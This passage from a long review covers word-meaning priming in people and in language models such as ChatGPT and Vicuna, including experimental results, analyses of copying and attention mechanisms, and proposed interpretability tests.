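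*Gaming experience affects the interpretation of ambiguous words* tried to separate the effect of playing video games from the effect of encountering their vocabulary. The words included "camp", which in video games means waiting in one place for an opponent. For words whose gaming meaning they knew, gamers gave gaming-related answers 28% of the time and non-gamers 15%. In a second experiment, people who had played for more years gave more such answers. The effect of time spent gaming was no longer significant once the researchers controlled for whether people followed gaming channels or message boards. This suggests that hearing and reading the words matters more than playing, though people who follow gaming channels may differ from other gamers in other ways.

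### Several encounters with the same word

*Retuning of Lexical-Semantic Representations* (Betts, Gilbert and colleagues, 2017) found that whether several encounters with an ambiguous word have a larger effect than one depends on how far apart the encounters are.

In their first experiment, 30 people heard short paragraphs that used a word such as "cabinet", in the sense of a group of ministers, once or three times. In the version with one use, "politicians" replaced the other two. The second experiment, with 55 people, used separate sentences and spaced the three sentences for each word about five minutes apart. The third, with 58 people, compared three sentences in a row with three spaced sentences. The table gives the relative increase in matching answers over unprimed words, 20 to 30 minutes later. Two figures for the third experiment are approximate because they come from multiplying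 the ratios in the paper.

| Encounters | First experiment | Second experiment | Third experiment |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | 16% | 24% | 29% |
| Three close together | 24% | – | about 33% |
| Three spaced | – | 62% | about 57% |

Three encounters close together had no reliable advantage over one. Three spaced encounters had a clear one, though they did not triple the effect.

Betts and colleagues discuss several possible reasons. Encountering the word again after only a few seconds may interrupt storage of the previous encounter. Or the word may still be so active that the extra boost fades quickly. They also point out that a word nearly always keeps the same meaning within one text or conversation, so a listener learns little more from three uses of "cabinet" in one paragraph than from one use about what the word will mean elsewhere. Their experiments do not distinguish between these possibilities.

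After the paragraphs about ministers, people in the first experiment also heard some of the same words in their dominant meanings, such as a cherry wood cabinet. When people had heard a word once in each meaning, their answers were close to the baseline. But they still gave more subordinate answers to these words than to words they had heard only in the dominant meaning, so the later encounter did not erase the effect of the earlier one. The two encounters shifted the answers in opposite directions, which repetition of the word alone could not do.

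### Print, stories and natural reading

Most of these experiments used spoken sentences and spoken test words. Gilbert, Davis and colleagues (2018), in *Listeners and Readers Generalize Their Experience With Word Meanings Across Modalities*, tested whether hearing a word in one meaning affects how people later read it, and vice versa. In an online experiment with 78 people, each word appeared first in a spoken or written sentence and about 20 minutes later as a spoken or written test word. The earlier sentence raised the share of answers that matched the word's meaning in that sentence by an average of 6.9 percentage points, from a baseline of 23%. Switching between speech and print did not reliably reduce the effect.

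They repeated the experiment with 181 people and a faster test. People saw or heard a word such as "toast", then saw "speech" and decided as quickly as possible whether the two were related. If they had earlier encountered a sentence that used "toast" in this sense, their correct answers were about 4% faster, and the odds of a correct answer were about 40% higher. These gains were again about as large when the word switched between spoken and written form. The results are evidence against the idea that priming arises only because people have time to think about their answers.

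Gilbert and colleagues also calculated how well each possibility fitted the results, because failing to find a difference does not show that there is none. In the word-association experiment, the assumption that a change of form makes no difference was about 49 times more likely than the alternative. However, the estimate of the difference was less precise than this ratio suggests, and it does not rule out a moderate advantage when the form stays the same.

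#### When the cue comes after the word

In "Sally worried about how crowded the ball would be", listeners know from "crowded" that the ball is probably a dance. In "Sally worried that the ball would be too crowded", many will first think of a round object and then have to correct themselves. Gilbert and colleagues used such pairs in four experiments in 2021. The early cue should produce stronger priming if priming depends on the meaning people choose first, while the late cue should if people learn most from correcting a mistake.

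Both versions could produce priming, but the version with the late cue had no significant effect when people could do the task without working out what "ball" meant. The researchers conclude that priming follows the meaning people finally settle on. A sentence can therefore fail to prime a word because the listener never properly worked out the word's meaning.

#### A cue from an earlier sentence

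Blott and colleagues (2022), in *Learning about the meanings of ambiguous words*, put the cue further from the ambiguous word. They wrote 66 three-sentence stories in which only the first sentence indicated the word's meaning. In one, Zoe's parents take her to a pet shop to choose a birthday present, she feels nervous, and then she sees "the litter". On average, about 12 words separated the first sentence from the ambiguous word. The analysis included 51 people, who were tested about 20 minutes after the stories.

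A single story raised the odds of a matching answer by about 70%. Listeners must therefore have used the first sentence to interpret "litter", since the rest of the story would also fit the meaning "rubbish".

Unlike the 2013 study, this one found no reliable link between how rare a meaning was and how much it benefited from priming. The trend was in the same direction, with more priming for words that had one strongly dominant meaning, but it was too uncertain to replicate or contradict the earlier result. Blott and colleagues suggest that differences in how strongly the stories indicated the meaning may have hidden the effect.

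#### Eye movements

People rarely have to say the first word that comes to mind, so priming in that task might not help with ordinary reading. Parker, Taylor and Rodd (2025), in *Readers Use Recent Experiences With Word Meanings*, tracked people's eyes as they read sentences that used words in their less common meanings, such as "boxer" for the dog. Matched control words with little ambiguity appeared in the same sentence frames. For some words, people had already read another sentence containing the word, a minute earlier in one experiment (28 people) and half an hour earlier in another (60 people).

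The researchers measured total reading time and go-past time, which is the time from when the eyes first land on a word until they move beyond it, including any looks back. At both delays, an earlier sentence reduced both measures more for ambiguous words than for control words. The control words show how much repetition alone helps, so the extra reduction suggests that the earlier sentence also primed the ambiguous word's meaning.

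However, people read ambiguous words more slowly when they have a rare meaning, so their reading times have more room to improve. A further condition in which people first read "boxer" as an athlete would help show where the benefit comes from. If this sped up later reading of "boxer" as a dog as much as an earlier mention of the dog did, the benefit would come from repeating the word rather than its meaning.

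### What changes in the mind

Researchers have proposed three main explanations for word-meaning priming. The earlier sentence might strengthen the link between a word's form and one of its meanings, change the representation of that meaning, or leave a memory that affects how people interpret the word later.

#### Stronger links from form to meaning

The first proposal came from the 2013 study and builds on a network model of how people recognise words. The network has one set of units for a word's spoken or written form and another for features of its meaning. The word "bark" first activates a mixture of features from the dog's noise and the tree's covering. Links between the meaning units then push this mixture towards one complete meaning. If every encounter with the tree meaning strengthens the links from "bark" to its features, the network will settle on that meaning more often.

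This would explain why "post" had a more lasting effect than "job", which has a different form. It would also explain why the effects of encounters with the same meaning can add up, why encounters with different meanings have opposing effects, and why rowers' preferences change over the years.

The transfer between speech and print is harder to explain. Spoken and written forms have separate links to meaning in these models, so strengthening one set should have less effect on the other. Gilbert and colleagues (2018) consider the possibility that reading a word also activates its sound and hearing it also activates its spelling, which would strengthen both sets of links. But earlier research on other kinds of priming suggests that reading activates sound more than listening activates spelling. Transfer should then have been stronger in one direction than the other, and the experiments did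 not show this difference.

The network also has trouble explaining why the effect fades, because it has no built-in way for links to weaken with time. Later words could disturb these links, since many words share the same units, but Rodd and colleagues doubt that this would produce the decline they measured. Gaskell adds that a single sentence has a substantial effect, even though it should hardly matter next to a lifetime of encounters with a word.

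#### Changes within the representation of meaning

An alternative is that the earlier sentence strengthens the links between the meaning units themselves. The units for the tree-covering meaning of "bark" would then activate one another more easily, and the network would settle on that meaning more often, whether the word was spoken or written. This explains the transfer between speech and print without further assumptions.

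This explanation alone does not account for the synonym experiment, however. "Job" and "post" share most of their features in the employment sense, so a sentence with "job" should strengthen nearly the same links as one with "post" and have nearly the same lasting effect. The results with "balloon" and "vessel" fit the explanation better than the results with "post" and "job".

A different kind of model avoids both problems by giving each meaning of each word a single unit that both speech and print activate. Encountering "post" in its employment sense would make that unit easier to activate by speech or print and leave the unit for "job" unchanged. But the model needs a separate stored entry for every sense, which supporters of the continuity view reject.

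#### A memory of the earlier sentence

Gaskell favours a different explanation, in which people store a memory of the sentence, including the context that gave the word its meaning. Later, the word alone brings back part of this memory, which makes them more likely to choose the same meaning. Their long-term knowledge of the word need not have changed. Gaskell attributes such memories to the hippocampus, a part of the brain that can store new experiences quickly, and stable word knowledge to the cortex, which learns more slowly.

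Memories of this kind fade while people are awake, which would explain the early decline. Sleep often helps preserve them, so the theory predicts that sleep should also preserve priming. Gaskell, Cairney and Rodd tested this in 2019. In their first experiment, priming survived two hours that included a nap and 12 hours that included a night's sleep. It shrank over two hours awake in the afternoon and disappeared over 12 hours awake during the day.

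People hear and read less when they are asleep, so sleep might only have protected the effect from interference. The second experiment tested everyone after 24 hours, so that both groups had a day awake and a night's sleep before the test. One group heard the sentences in the evening and slept soon afterwards, while the other heard them in the morning and spent the day awake first. Only the evening group still showed priming. Early sleep seems to have made the effect more resistant to interference the next day, which supports a role for sleep in storing it. But sleep might also stabilise changes to the links between a word and its meaning, so the result does not prove that priming depends on a memory of the sentence.

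Several other findings count against a detailed memory of the sentence. Such a memory would probably include the speaker's voice, so hearing the same voice again should help people recall it. In the radio experiment, priming was no stronger when the test word was in the same presenter's voice, even among the 352 people who recognised the speaker. People also rarely answered with words from the earlier sentence, and the effect in the 2013 study remained when the researchers removed those answers. The effect also does not seem to depend on deliberate recall. Only 14% of the same-day radio listeners noticed a connection with the paragraphs, and priming still declined with delay in the same way when the researchers excluded those listeners.

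Gaskell responds that the memory may keep the gist of the sentence but lose details such as the voice and the exact words. This would fit the transfer between speech and print and the effect of "vessel" on "balloon". But it makes the theory harder to test, and it doesn't clearly explain the synonym experiment, because a sentence about accepting a post has the same gist as one about accepting a job.

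The explanations can also be combined. In Gaskell's account, a memory of the sentence affects interpretation for the first few hours, and sleep gradually transfers some of its content to stable word knowledge. Rodd and colleagues also allow that the priming of a single word and the habits of experienced rowers may have different causes. A useful test would repeat the synonym control with a night's sleep between hearing the word and being tested. If sleep preserves a memory of the gist, people who hear "job" shortly before bed should give more job-related answers to "post" the next morning. If the lasting change is specific to the word "post", only people who heard "post" should do so.

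## Word-meaning priming tested on language models

In the 2013 experiment on people, a sentence containing "post" still affected how they interpreted the word 20 minutes later, while a sentence with "job" instead affected it for only a few minutes. Cai and colleagues adapted the experiment for chatbots and kept both kinds of sentence, because comparing them shows how much of the effect depends on the word itself.

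### The experiment on ChatGPT and Vicuna

A script acted as the user. It told ChatGPT that it would send a list of unrelated sentences that ChatGPT only had to read, and then sent 44 sentences in one message. Thirteen used an ambiguous word in its subordinate meaning, such as the one about the post in the accountancy firm. Another 13 used a synonym in place of the ambiguous word, such as "job" for "post", and the other 18 were fillers.

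The script then sent 39 ambiguous words one at a time, in random order, and asked for one word or phrase associated with each. Thirteen of the words had appeared in the list's sentences, 13 had been replaced there by a synonym, and 13 had no related sentence. Each word's condition varied between versions of the list, so the researchers could compare responses to the same word across conditions. With 1,000 runs per word, the averages for these 39 words are precise, but they are weak evidence of how other ambiguous words would behave.

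To classify the answers, Cai and colleagues looked them up in Gilbert and Rodd's database of human associations. About half of the distinct word-answer pairs were not in it. Two native speakers classified those 516 pairs without knowing the condition, and a third settled the 9.7% on which they disagreed. The table shows how many answers fitted the subordinate meaning.

| Earlier sentence | ChatGPT | Vicuna |
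|---|---|---|
| With the same word ("post") | 53% | 32% |
| With a synonym ("job") | 38% | 19% |
| None | 33% | 15% |

Part of the rise from the last row to the first could come from the topic of employment. The sentence with "job" keeps that topic without repeating "post", so the gap between the first two rows is a better estimate of the effect of repeating the word. That gap is 15 of the 20 percentage points in ChatGPT and 13 of the 17 in Vicuna, about three quarters of the rise in each. The small rise after "job" is not statistically significant in either model, though it is close in ChatGPT (p = 0.057). If anything, "job" is a clearer cue to employment than "post", so this control may understate the effect of repetition.

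### How much of the effect is repeated wording

A model could answer "post" with "firm", which fits the job meaning, simply by copying the word from the earlier sentence. Cai and colleagues therefore ran a second analysis that excluded any answer that was a form of a word in the related sentence, such as "firms" or "accept".

| Earlier sentence | ChatGPT, all answers | ChatGPT, no repeats | Vicuna, all answers | Vicuna, no repeats |
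|---|---|---|---|---|
| Same word | 53% | 47% | 32% | 15% |
| Synonym | 38% | 22% | 19% | 11% |
| None | 33% | 33% | 15% | 9% |

When answers that may have been copied were excluded, the advantage of priming with the same word over giving no sentence fell from 20 points to 14 for ChatGPT and from 17 to 6 for Vicuna. If all the excluded answers had fitted the primed meaning, they would have made up about a fifth of ChatGPT's fitting answers after same-word priming and over half of Vicuna's. Copying could therefore explain much of the effect in Vicuna but only a modest part of it in ChatGPT.

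The synonym row is less useful here. "Job" is an obvious answer to "post", but this analysis excludes it only when "job" was in the sentence, which probably explains why ChatGPT's figure drops below its baseline. The researchers had planned to make this their main analysis but changed their minds because of this uneven exclusion. Vicuna's baseline also fell from 15% to 9%, which is odd because that condition had no sentence to copy from, and the paper doesn't explain it.

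A newer study, *Patterns of Priming in Production* (Pucci, Li and Sinclair, 2026), suggests that models reuse wording along with other features of a text. It examined structural priming, the tendency to reuse a recent grammatical pattern. For example, "The woman gave the man the book" and "The woman gave the book to the man" describe the same event with different patterns. The researchers tested seven base models, which are trained to predict text but not to hold conversations. They gave each model a sentence with one of these patterns and then the start of another sentence, such as "The lawyer saved the". The models used a given pattern more often after a sentence with that pattern than after a sentence with the other pattern, a sentence with neither, or no sentence at all.

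Pucci and colleagues then compared the continuations that reused the pattern with those that did not. The ones that reused it were closer to the earlier sentence in meaning and shared more of its words. For the model Phi-2, overlap in words and word sequences was scored from 0 to 100. When the two sentences were otherwise unrelated, continuations that reused the pattern averaged 6.7 and the rest averaged 4.3. When the second sentence began with a noun from the first, the averages were 10.1 and 5.1.

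Some of this overlap comes from the grammar, because two sentences built like "gave the book to the man" will both contain "to". The comparison also can't show whether repeated words lead to repeated grammar or the other way round. Cai and colleagues found a similar link when they tested structural priming in ChatGPT. The effect was 15 points when both sentences had the same verb and 10 when the verbs differed. An experimenter who counts job-related answers should therefore expect the accountancy sentence to make both its own words and the job meaning of "post" more likely.

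### A comparison with people on the same task

Cai and colleagues compared the chatbots with results from earlier human studies that used slightly different materials. Duan, Xiao and colleagues (2024) gave people and 20 models the same ten tasks, including word-meaning priming, for *HLB*, a benchmark of how humanlike models' language use is. Each of the 1,905 people whose data they kept did one trial per task, and each model gave 100 responses per item.

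Llama-3.1-70B gave the primed meaning 52% of the time after a sentence with the same word and 38% of the time after one with a synonym. People did so 20% and 18% of the time. Duan and colleagues call this the least humanlike result of the ten tasks and conclude that models are primed too strongly.

The human gap of 2 points is surprisingly small, and there are several possible reasons for it.

- The whole session took about eight minutes, so people saw the test word soon after the sentence. "Job" still affects "post" after three minutes, which means the synonym may have primed people too and narrowed the gap.
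- Nothing required people to work out what the ambiguous word meant in the first sentence. Earlier experiments found that priming can fail when people don't.
- The words came from a British study, but the participants lived in both the United Kingdom and the United States, where some of the words have different common meanings.
- The estimate is imprecise. If half the people were in each condition, the true gap could plausibly be anything from slightly below zero to about 5 points.

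The study had no condition without a related sentence, so we can't tell whether both sentences primed people strongly or neither had much effect. The first would be true if people would have given the primed meaning 10% of the time without any sentence, and the second if they would have given it 18% of the time.

The procedure also differed between people and models. People saw the sentence and the test word on separate pages, to make them less likely to notice the connection. The models got the instructions, the sentence and the word in one prompt, where a sentence about a post could easily pass for a hint about how to interpret "post". This may not have mattered much, since Llama's 52% and 38% are almost the same as ChatGPT's 53% and 38%, even though ChatGPT had dozens of other sentences to process. But a fair comparison would need a baseline and the same separation for both people and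 models.

Duan and colleagues also gave every model a humanlikeness score for each task:

score = 1 − ½ [D(P ‖ M) + D(Q ‖ M)]

P and Q are the distributions of human and model answers, M is their average, and D is the KL divergence used earlier to compare predictions. The score is 1 for identical distributions and 0 for distributions that don't overlap, and the paper reports it on a scale of 0 to 100. On word-meaning priming, scores ranged from 2 for GPT-4o to 26 for zephyr-7b-beta, a much smaller model. Llama-3.1-70B scored 6.

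These scores probably have little to do with priming. If we sorted answers only by whether they fit the primed meaning, comparing 52% with 20% would give a score of about 92. Differences between individual words could lower the average, but not as far as 6. The formula must have compared something more detailed, most likely the exact words that people and models gave. A model that always answered "job" could get a very low score if people said "work", "office" and "career", even though both had chosen the same meaning. Xiao, Duan and colleagues (2025) found that the associations of GPT-4 and Llama-3.1 are less varied than those of people. The percentages are therefore better evidence about priming than the scores, but the paper reports them for only one model.

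### Distance between the sentence and the test word

Priming in people fades over minutes and hours. A language model has no comparable measure of time, and *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* (2022) argues that priming experiments therefore do not carry over to it naturally. The closest equivalent to a delay is the amount of text between the priming sentence and the test word.

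This distance varied in Cai and colleagues' ChatGPT experiment, although they did not set out to vary it. They presented all 39 words in one chat in random order, so the first word followed the list directly, while the last came after 38 other words and ChatGPT's answers to them. They used a single chat because it was sometimes hard to get a session with ChatGPT at the time. They could have checked whether words near the end showed less priming, but they do not report doing so.

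The Vicuna experiment tested only one word per run, so earlier answers could not affect later ones. Vicuna still showed priming, so the effect in ChatGPT probably does not depend on earlier answers. However, the paper is unclear about what came before the word. It describes the Vicuna experiments in general as having no fillers and one trial per run, but it describes the priming test as giving both chatbots all 44 sentences. If Vicuna saw only one related sentence, the experiment did not test priming over a distance.

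In *Automatic or Controlled?*, Ren and Wang (2026) varied the distance between repetitions of a word, though they studied repetition in general, not ambiguous words. They asked 15 models with 1.5 to 14 billion parameters to classify nouns as living or nonliving. Each noun appeared four times, with 1, 3, 7 or 15 other trials in between. They measured how much more strongly a model favoured the right answer the fourth time than the first.

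All seven base models benefited strongly from repetition at every distance. The other eight were instruct models, which developers have trained further to follow instructions, as with ChatGPT and Vicuna. They mostly benefited less, and in five of them the benefit shrank reliably with distance. In the largest Qwen model, repetition ended up making the right answer less likely. A second task, in which models filled in a missing word that had appeared earlier, showed the same difference between base and instruct models.

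This is only a weak reason to expect word-meaning priming to fade with distance in chatbots. In the classification task, the model's earlier answers were still in the text, so it could find "tiger" and copy "living". When Ren and Wang replaced those answers with dots, base models kept only about 15% of the benefit from repetition, and seven of the eight instruct models did worse on repeated words than on new ones. In the word-association test, the model responds to each word only once, so it has no earlier answer to copy.

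ChatGPT's answers date from January 2023 and the models in HLB from 2024 or earlier, so we can't infer from these percentages how large the effect is in current models. Neither of the 2026 studies repeats the word-meaning test, and both use small open models far less capable than that year's strongest chatbots.

### Published materials and the wording of the task

The human experiment was published about ten years before ChatGPT was tested, so the training data may have included descriptions of it. Cai and colleagues think it unlikely that the chatbots simply learned the effect from such papers. They removed 14 words that earlier papers had used as examples, including "post", and report the same pattern for the remaining 25.

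This check seems to contain a mistake. In all but one comparison, the figures for the 25 words are identical to those for all 39, including the averages, standard errors and p-values. That is almost impossible after removing more than a third of the words. The one comparison that differs matches a result from the analysis without repeated answers. The authors may well have done the check and pasted in the wrong numbers, but the published figures do not support their reply.

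Their conclusion is still plausible for another reason. A model that had memorised typical answers to "post" would give them in all three conditions, so they could not explain a difference between conditions. To produce the difference from memory, the model would have to recognise the experiment from a list of sentences and then give more job-related answers only when "post" had been in the list.

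The wording of the task is harder to rule out as an influence on the result. *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology* (2025) reports that models do not respond as people do when small changes to a text alter its meaning. The priming experiment used one set of instructions, which described both the sentences and the later words as unrelated. Leaving out this remark, or telling the chatbot to remember the sentences, might have made the effect larger or smaller.

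The task itself may also favour a large effect. *Integrating Linguistic Theory and Neural Language Models* describes an experiment that put a related word before a sentence with a gap for BERT to fill. The related word made the expected answer more likely when the sentence left many answers open, but less likely when the sentence already pointed to that answer. The word "post" on its own leaves the meaning as open as possible, so priming could be much weaker in ordinary conversation, where the surrounding words usually settle the meaning.

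### When the speaker's identity shifts the meaning

Cai and colleagues also tested whether information about the user can shift a word's meaning when the word has not appeared before. Their script first presented the user as either a British student at King's College London or an American student at the City University of New York. It then asked for associates of 36 words with different British and American meanings, mixed with 20 fillers. For "bonnet", the response "hat" counted as the American meaning and "car" as the British one.

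| Supposed user | ChatGPT, American meaning | Vicuna, American meaning |
|---|---|---|
| American | 46% | 62% |
| British | 36% | 33% |

These percentages leave out answers that fitted neither meaning, which made up 12% of ChatGPT's answers and 40% of Vicuna's. Vicuna's larger shift is therefore based on only 60% of its answers.

The introduction did not contain "bonnet", so the change must have come from the description of the user, not from an earlier use of the word. In the priming experiment, however, a sentence about a job had little effect on "post" unless it contained the word. One likely reason is that a chatbot can apply the user's nationality to every word in the dialect test, while the accountancy sentence was one of 44 and was relevant to only one test word.

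For this experiment the researchers did analyse the order in which the words appeared, and found that the introduction influenced ChatGPT less as the chat went on. They note that earlier human experiments showed no such decline, and suggest that the introduction carried less weight as more text followed it. But people heard the speaker's accent throughout, whereas ChatGPT read about the user's background once, which could also explain the decline. This difference also makes the overall comparison uneven. The chatbots responded more strongly to the user's dialect than people did, but a direct statement is a clearer cue than an accent.

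Real users rarely state their dialect. *DialectLLM* (2026), which tests how well models identify varieties of English, gives the example of a shopping assistant asked to buy red pants. A British customer would mean underwear, while an American would mean trousers. Over a longer conversation, the customer's spelling, grammar and choice of words may reveal which is meant, but a chatbot would have to combine many weak cues, which is harder than using a single explicit introduction.

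### What would separate the three routes

The advantage of "post" over "job" is consistent with all three ways an earlier use can affect a later one. The later "post" might draw on the words around the earlier "post", on the earlier word's own vector, or on an induction circuit that copies what followed it. In each case, the repeated word helps the model find the relevant earlier sentence. The analysis that excluded repeated answers shows that literal copying can't be the whole explanation, at least in ChatGPT, but a model could also copy the idea of employment without copying any word.

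Cai and colleagues measured only answers, and further analysis of those answers couldn't settle the question. Repeating the experiment on an open chat model could settle it if researchers also recorded the vector at the later "post" in all three conditions. They could adapt the method from a study of Spanish and Portuguese. *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?* (2026) takes strings that could be in either language, adds text that is clearly in one of them, and measures how far the string's vector moves towards the average vector for that language. For "post", researchers would use the average vectors for its job and mail senses.

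Researchers could then use activation patching to measure how much of the effect is caused by a shift towards the job sense. They would copy the vector at the later "post" from primed runs into unprimed ones. If an open model gave the same percentages as ChatGPT and patching raised its job-related answers from 33% to 43%, the vector could produce about half of the effect. Researchers should also copy the vector from unprimed runs into primed ones, because a model might have two paths that can each produce the effect alone.

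Layer choice matters more here than it did for Scott and colleagues, who found the strongest effects in late layers. In a chat, the answer begins a few tokens after "post", and the model can use a changed vector at "post" only through attention in the layers after the change. A change near the last layer would come too late to affect the answer. The researchers would need to try early and middle layers, and probably several at once.

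If the vector does carry the effect, cutting individual attention links, as suggested earlier, would help to separate the first two routes. Switching off whole attention heads may be less informative in a chat model. Ren and Wang ablated the ten heads whose attention to earlier occurrences best predicted the benefit of repetition. In the base version of LLaMA 3, the benefit fell from 6.89 to 2.62 on their logarithmic scale, compared with 6.12 when they ablated random heads. In the instruct version, it fell only from 2.05 to 1.97. The heads that produce priming in a base model may therefore not be the ones that produce it in the chatbot built from that model.

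## Does the likeness between people and models go beyond the outcome?

The last premise of Cai and colleagues' explanation is that a chatbot's response to "post" resembles word-meaning priming in people. This could mean three things. People and chatbots may show the same behaviour, since both answer "post" with job-related words more often after the accountancy sentence. They may also perform the same function, using recent evidence to predict what a word is likely to mean. Or the same kind of mechanism may produce the effect in both. They could share the behaviour and the function without sharing the mechanism, just as a sundial and a wristwatch both tell the time but work so differently that studying one would teach us little about the other.

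People and models behave broadly alike, and in both, repeating the ambiguous word usually has more effect than mentioning its topic. But the share of matching answers can only rise, fall or stay the same, so a change in the same direction is weak evidence that people and models share a function or mechanism.

### Why a recent use is useful evidence

A word tends to keep the same meaning within a text. Gale, Church and Yarowsky noticed this while building programs to identify word senses, and tested it in *One Sense Per Discourse* (1992). They and two colleagues judged pairs of encyclopedia passages that contained the same ambiguous noun, such as "antenna" or "deposit". In 51 of the 54 pairs (94%) from the same article, the noun had the same sense in both passages. One of the three researchers also examined five of the nouns in a more varied collection of English and found the same sense in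 102 of 106 pairs. The paper's main figure of 98% includes words with only one sense, so 94% is the relevant number here.

Part of this agreement would occur by chance. If a word has two meanings and 80% of its uses have the dominant one, two unrelated uses will share a meaning 68% of the time (0.8 × 0.8 + 0.2 × 0.2). We can't calculate the chance level for the study's nouns from its comparison pairs, because the researchers chose those pairs to have different senses.

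To see how much a recent use should matter, suppose that "post" means a job in 20% of its uses and mail in the other 80%, and that two uses in one text share a meaning 94% of the time. Out of 100 pairs of uses, we would expect:

| | Later use means job | Later use means mail |
|---|---|---|
| **Earlier use means job** | 17 | 3 |
| **Earlier use means mail** | 3 | 77 |

The earlier use means a job in 20 pairs, and the later use does too in 17 of them. Someone who has just read "post" in the job sense should therefore raise the probability of that sense from 20% to 85%. Bayes' rule gives the same answer. It multiplies the odds before the evidence by how much more likely the evidence is if the later use means a job than if it means mail:

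(20 / 80) × (0.85 / 0.0375) ≈ 5.67, or a probability of 85%

Here 0.85 is 17 out of 20, and 0.0375 is 3 out of 80.

In a priming experiment, the bare word may be unrelated to the earlier sentence. Suppose there is a 12% chance that the two belong to the same conversation. The probability of the job sense is then 0.12 × 85% + 0.88 × 20%, or about 28%. People gave this share of matching answers after 20 minutes in the laboratory experiment with a 20% baseline. ChatGPT's baseline was 33%, and the same calculation requires a chance of about 35% to reach its 53%. We chose the 12% and the 35% to fit the results, so the match is not evidence that people or chatbots do this calculation. A higher chance is still reasonable for a chatbot, since it receives the sentence and the test word in one continuous text.

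The calculation makes a prediction that we did not build in. If the earlier "post" meant mail, the probability of mail should rise only from 80% to 82%, and the 2013 study of people found that dominant meanings hardly changed. The effect should also weaken as the two uses become less likely to belong together, which for people happens with time.

Training on next-token prediction favors learning the same regularity. If an earlier "post" meant a job, the words after the next "post" are more likely to concern jobs too, so a model that uses this information will predict them better. This argument from usefulness makes a shared function plausible but doesn't establish it. A direct test would make recent use misleading, for example with a long text in which every ambiguous word changes its meaning each time it appears. If priming serves prediction, it should shrink or even reverse as the text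 goes on.

Even a clear result would not show whether people and models use the same mechanism. Gale and colleagues proposed adding their finding as a rule in programs that identify word senses. Such a program would use an earlier "post" to interpret a later one, as people do, but we would learn nothing about human memory from its rule.

### What remains of the earlier sentence

Processing the accountancy sentence doesn't change a chatbot's parameters. The text remains, along with the keys and values computed from it, which attention uses again when "post" reappears. A model can process only a limited amount of text at once, called its context window. If the sentence drops out of the window and the software recomputes the vectors for the remaining text, the sentence can affect later output only through text it influenced, such as the chatbot's answer of "work". A new chat starts with the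 same parameters as the old one.

In people, the effect of recent use fades gradually, and many encounters with a meaning may add up to lasting habits like those of experienced rowers. Conversations leave no such habits in a model unless its developers train it further on those conversations.

#### Delay

Waiting an hour before sending "post" would make no difference to a chatbot, because the text would be the same, but the position of the earlier word could matter. Bajaj, Mistry and colleagues (2026) examined this in *Temporal Dependencies in In-Context Learning*, using a task based on research into human memory. When people recall a list of words in any order, remembering one word tends to bring back its neighbours. The next word they recall is most likely to be the one that came just after it in the list, and the likelihood falls gradually with distance in both directions.

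The researchers gave eight models a list of 500 common words in random order, then repeated a word from the middle. They measured the probability that each word in the list would come next, and averaged the results over 5,000 random orders to remove the effect of links in meaning between words. In five of the models, the probability peaked sharply at the word that had followed the repeated one and was nearly flat elsewhere. The peak depended largely on induction heads. In a version of Mistral trained to follow instructions, ablating 100 of these heads lowered the probability of that word from about 4% to 1.4%, while ablating 100 random heads raised it to 6.9%.

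In the accountancy sentence, "accountancy" and "firm" are three and four words after "post". A memory that works like human list recall would make both words easier to retrieve, along with the "in" directly after "post". In the random lists, the models gave words three or four positions away no clear advantage over words hundreds of positions away. But words in real sentences are linked by meaning, so a model might still connect "post" with "firm" in other ways.

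#### Repetition

People benefit more from several encounters with a word when they are spaced out over time. The basic attention formula does not produce this effect. In the worked example with "bank", one earlier use near a river gave the later "bank" a river share of about 48%. Two more such uses would raise this to about 51%, if we ignore their effects on each other. The increase is small because the weights must still add up to 1, and it would be the same however far apart the three uses were. Real models also represent position, so spacing could affect them, but the formula gives no reason to expect an advantage for spaced repetition.

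#### Competing uses

A conversation may also use "post" in both senses. Psychologists call it proactive interference when older information disrupts memory for newer information, and retroactive interference when the reverse happens. When people learn pairs of items, retroactive interference is usually stronger, though this depends on the task.

Chattaraj and Raj (2026), in *LLMs Remember First, Forget Last*, found the reverse in language models. They gave 39 models a stream of entries such as "visual art: impressionism" and later "visual art: baroque". Each of the 46 categories received between 3 and 300 values. They then asked for either the first or the latest value in each category. With 3 values per category, the models averaged about 94% on both questions. With 300, they got the first value right 25% of the time and the latest value 3% of the time. More than half of their wrong answers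 for the latest value were earlier values from the same category.

Chattaraj and Raj report this imbalance in every model, using a score that combines all the levels. Some of these scores look unreliable. GPT-5 and o1 have the same score for remembering first values, although with 300 values GPT-5's accuracy was 38% and o1's was 100%. The averages still show a clear difference, and earlier research supports part of it. Wang and Sun (2025), in *Unable to Forget*, found that accuracy on the latest value fell towards zero as older values accumulated, even though the latest value came just before the question. Telling the models to ignore the older values helped only a little.

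If these results applied to word meanings, a chatbot that had read "post" as a job many times and then as mail might keep favouring the job. But the priming experiments used only one earlier sentence per word, and with as few as 3 competing values the models answered both questions well. The models also had to give a value by its place in the order, whereas a word-association test only requires saying what comes to mind. After people heard a word once in each meaning, their answers were close to the baseline. Running the same experiment on a chatbot, with the order of the meanings reversed in half of the runs, would give a better comparison.

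### Could people also be consulting stored text?

If human priming comes from a memory of the earlier sentence, people and chatbots differ less. In Gaskell's account, people combine stable word knowledge with memories of recent sentences. A transformer also combines two sources, its fixed parameters and the text it has received. In both cases, reading "post" could retrieve information from the accountancy sentence without changing long-term knowledge of the word.

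Gaskell also describes an experiment in which priming affected grammar. People who had encountered a word such as "loan" in its less common role as a verb were more likely to use it as a verb when they made up a sentence about 20 minutes later. A stored record of recent language could influence both meaning and grammar. Language models also reuse grammatical patterns from earlier text.

Ji-An, Benna and colleagues (2024), in *Linking In-context Learning in Transformers to Human Episodic Memory*, make the parallel more exact. They compare induction heads with an established model of how people recall lists, called contextual maintenance and retrieval. In this model, people store each word together with a mental context that changes a little with every new word:

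new context = ρ × old context + β × input from the current word

The number β controls how fast the context changes, and ρ keeps its overall size constant. Because the context changes slowly, neighbouring words have similar contexts. Recalling a word brings back its context, which helps recall the words around it.

Ji-An and colleagues show that two attention heads in successive layers can do something similar. The first finds where the current word appeared before, and the second uses that position to find the word that came next. They then fitted the human memory model to the attention scores of heads in 12 language models. For the strongest induction heads, it fitted much better than a bell curve with the same number of adjustable values, and the fitted values of β were in a similar range to those for people. In most of the language models they tested, ablating the heads that best matched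 the memory model impaired the use of earlier text more than ablating random heads did.

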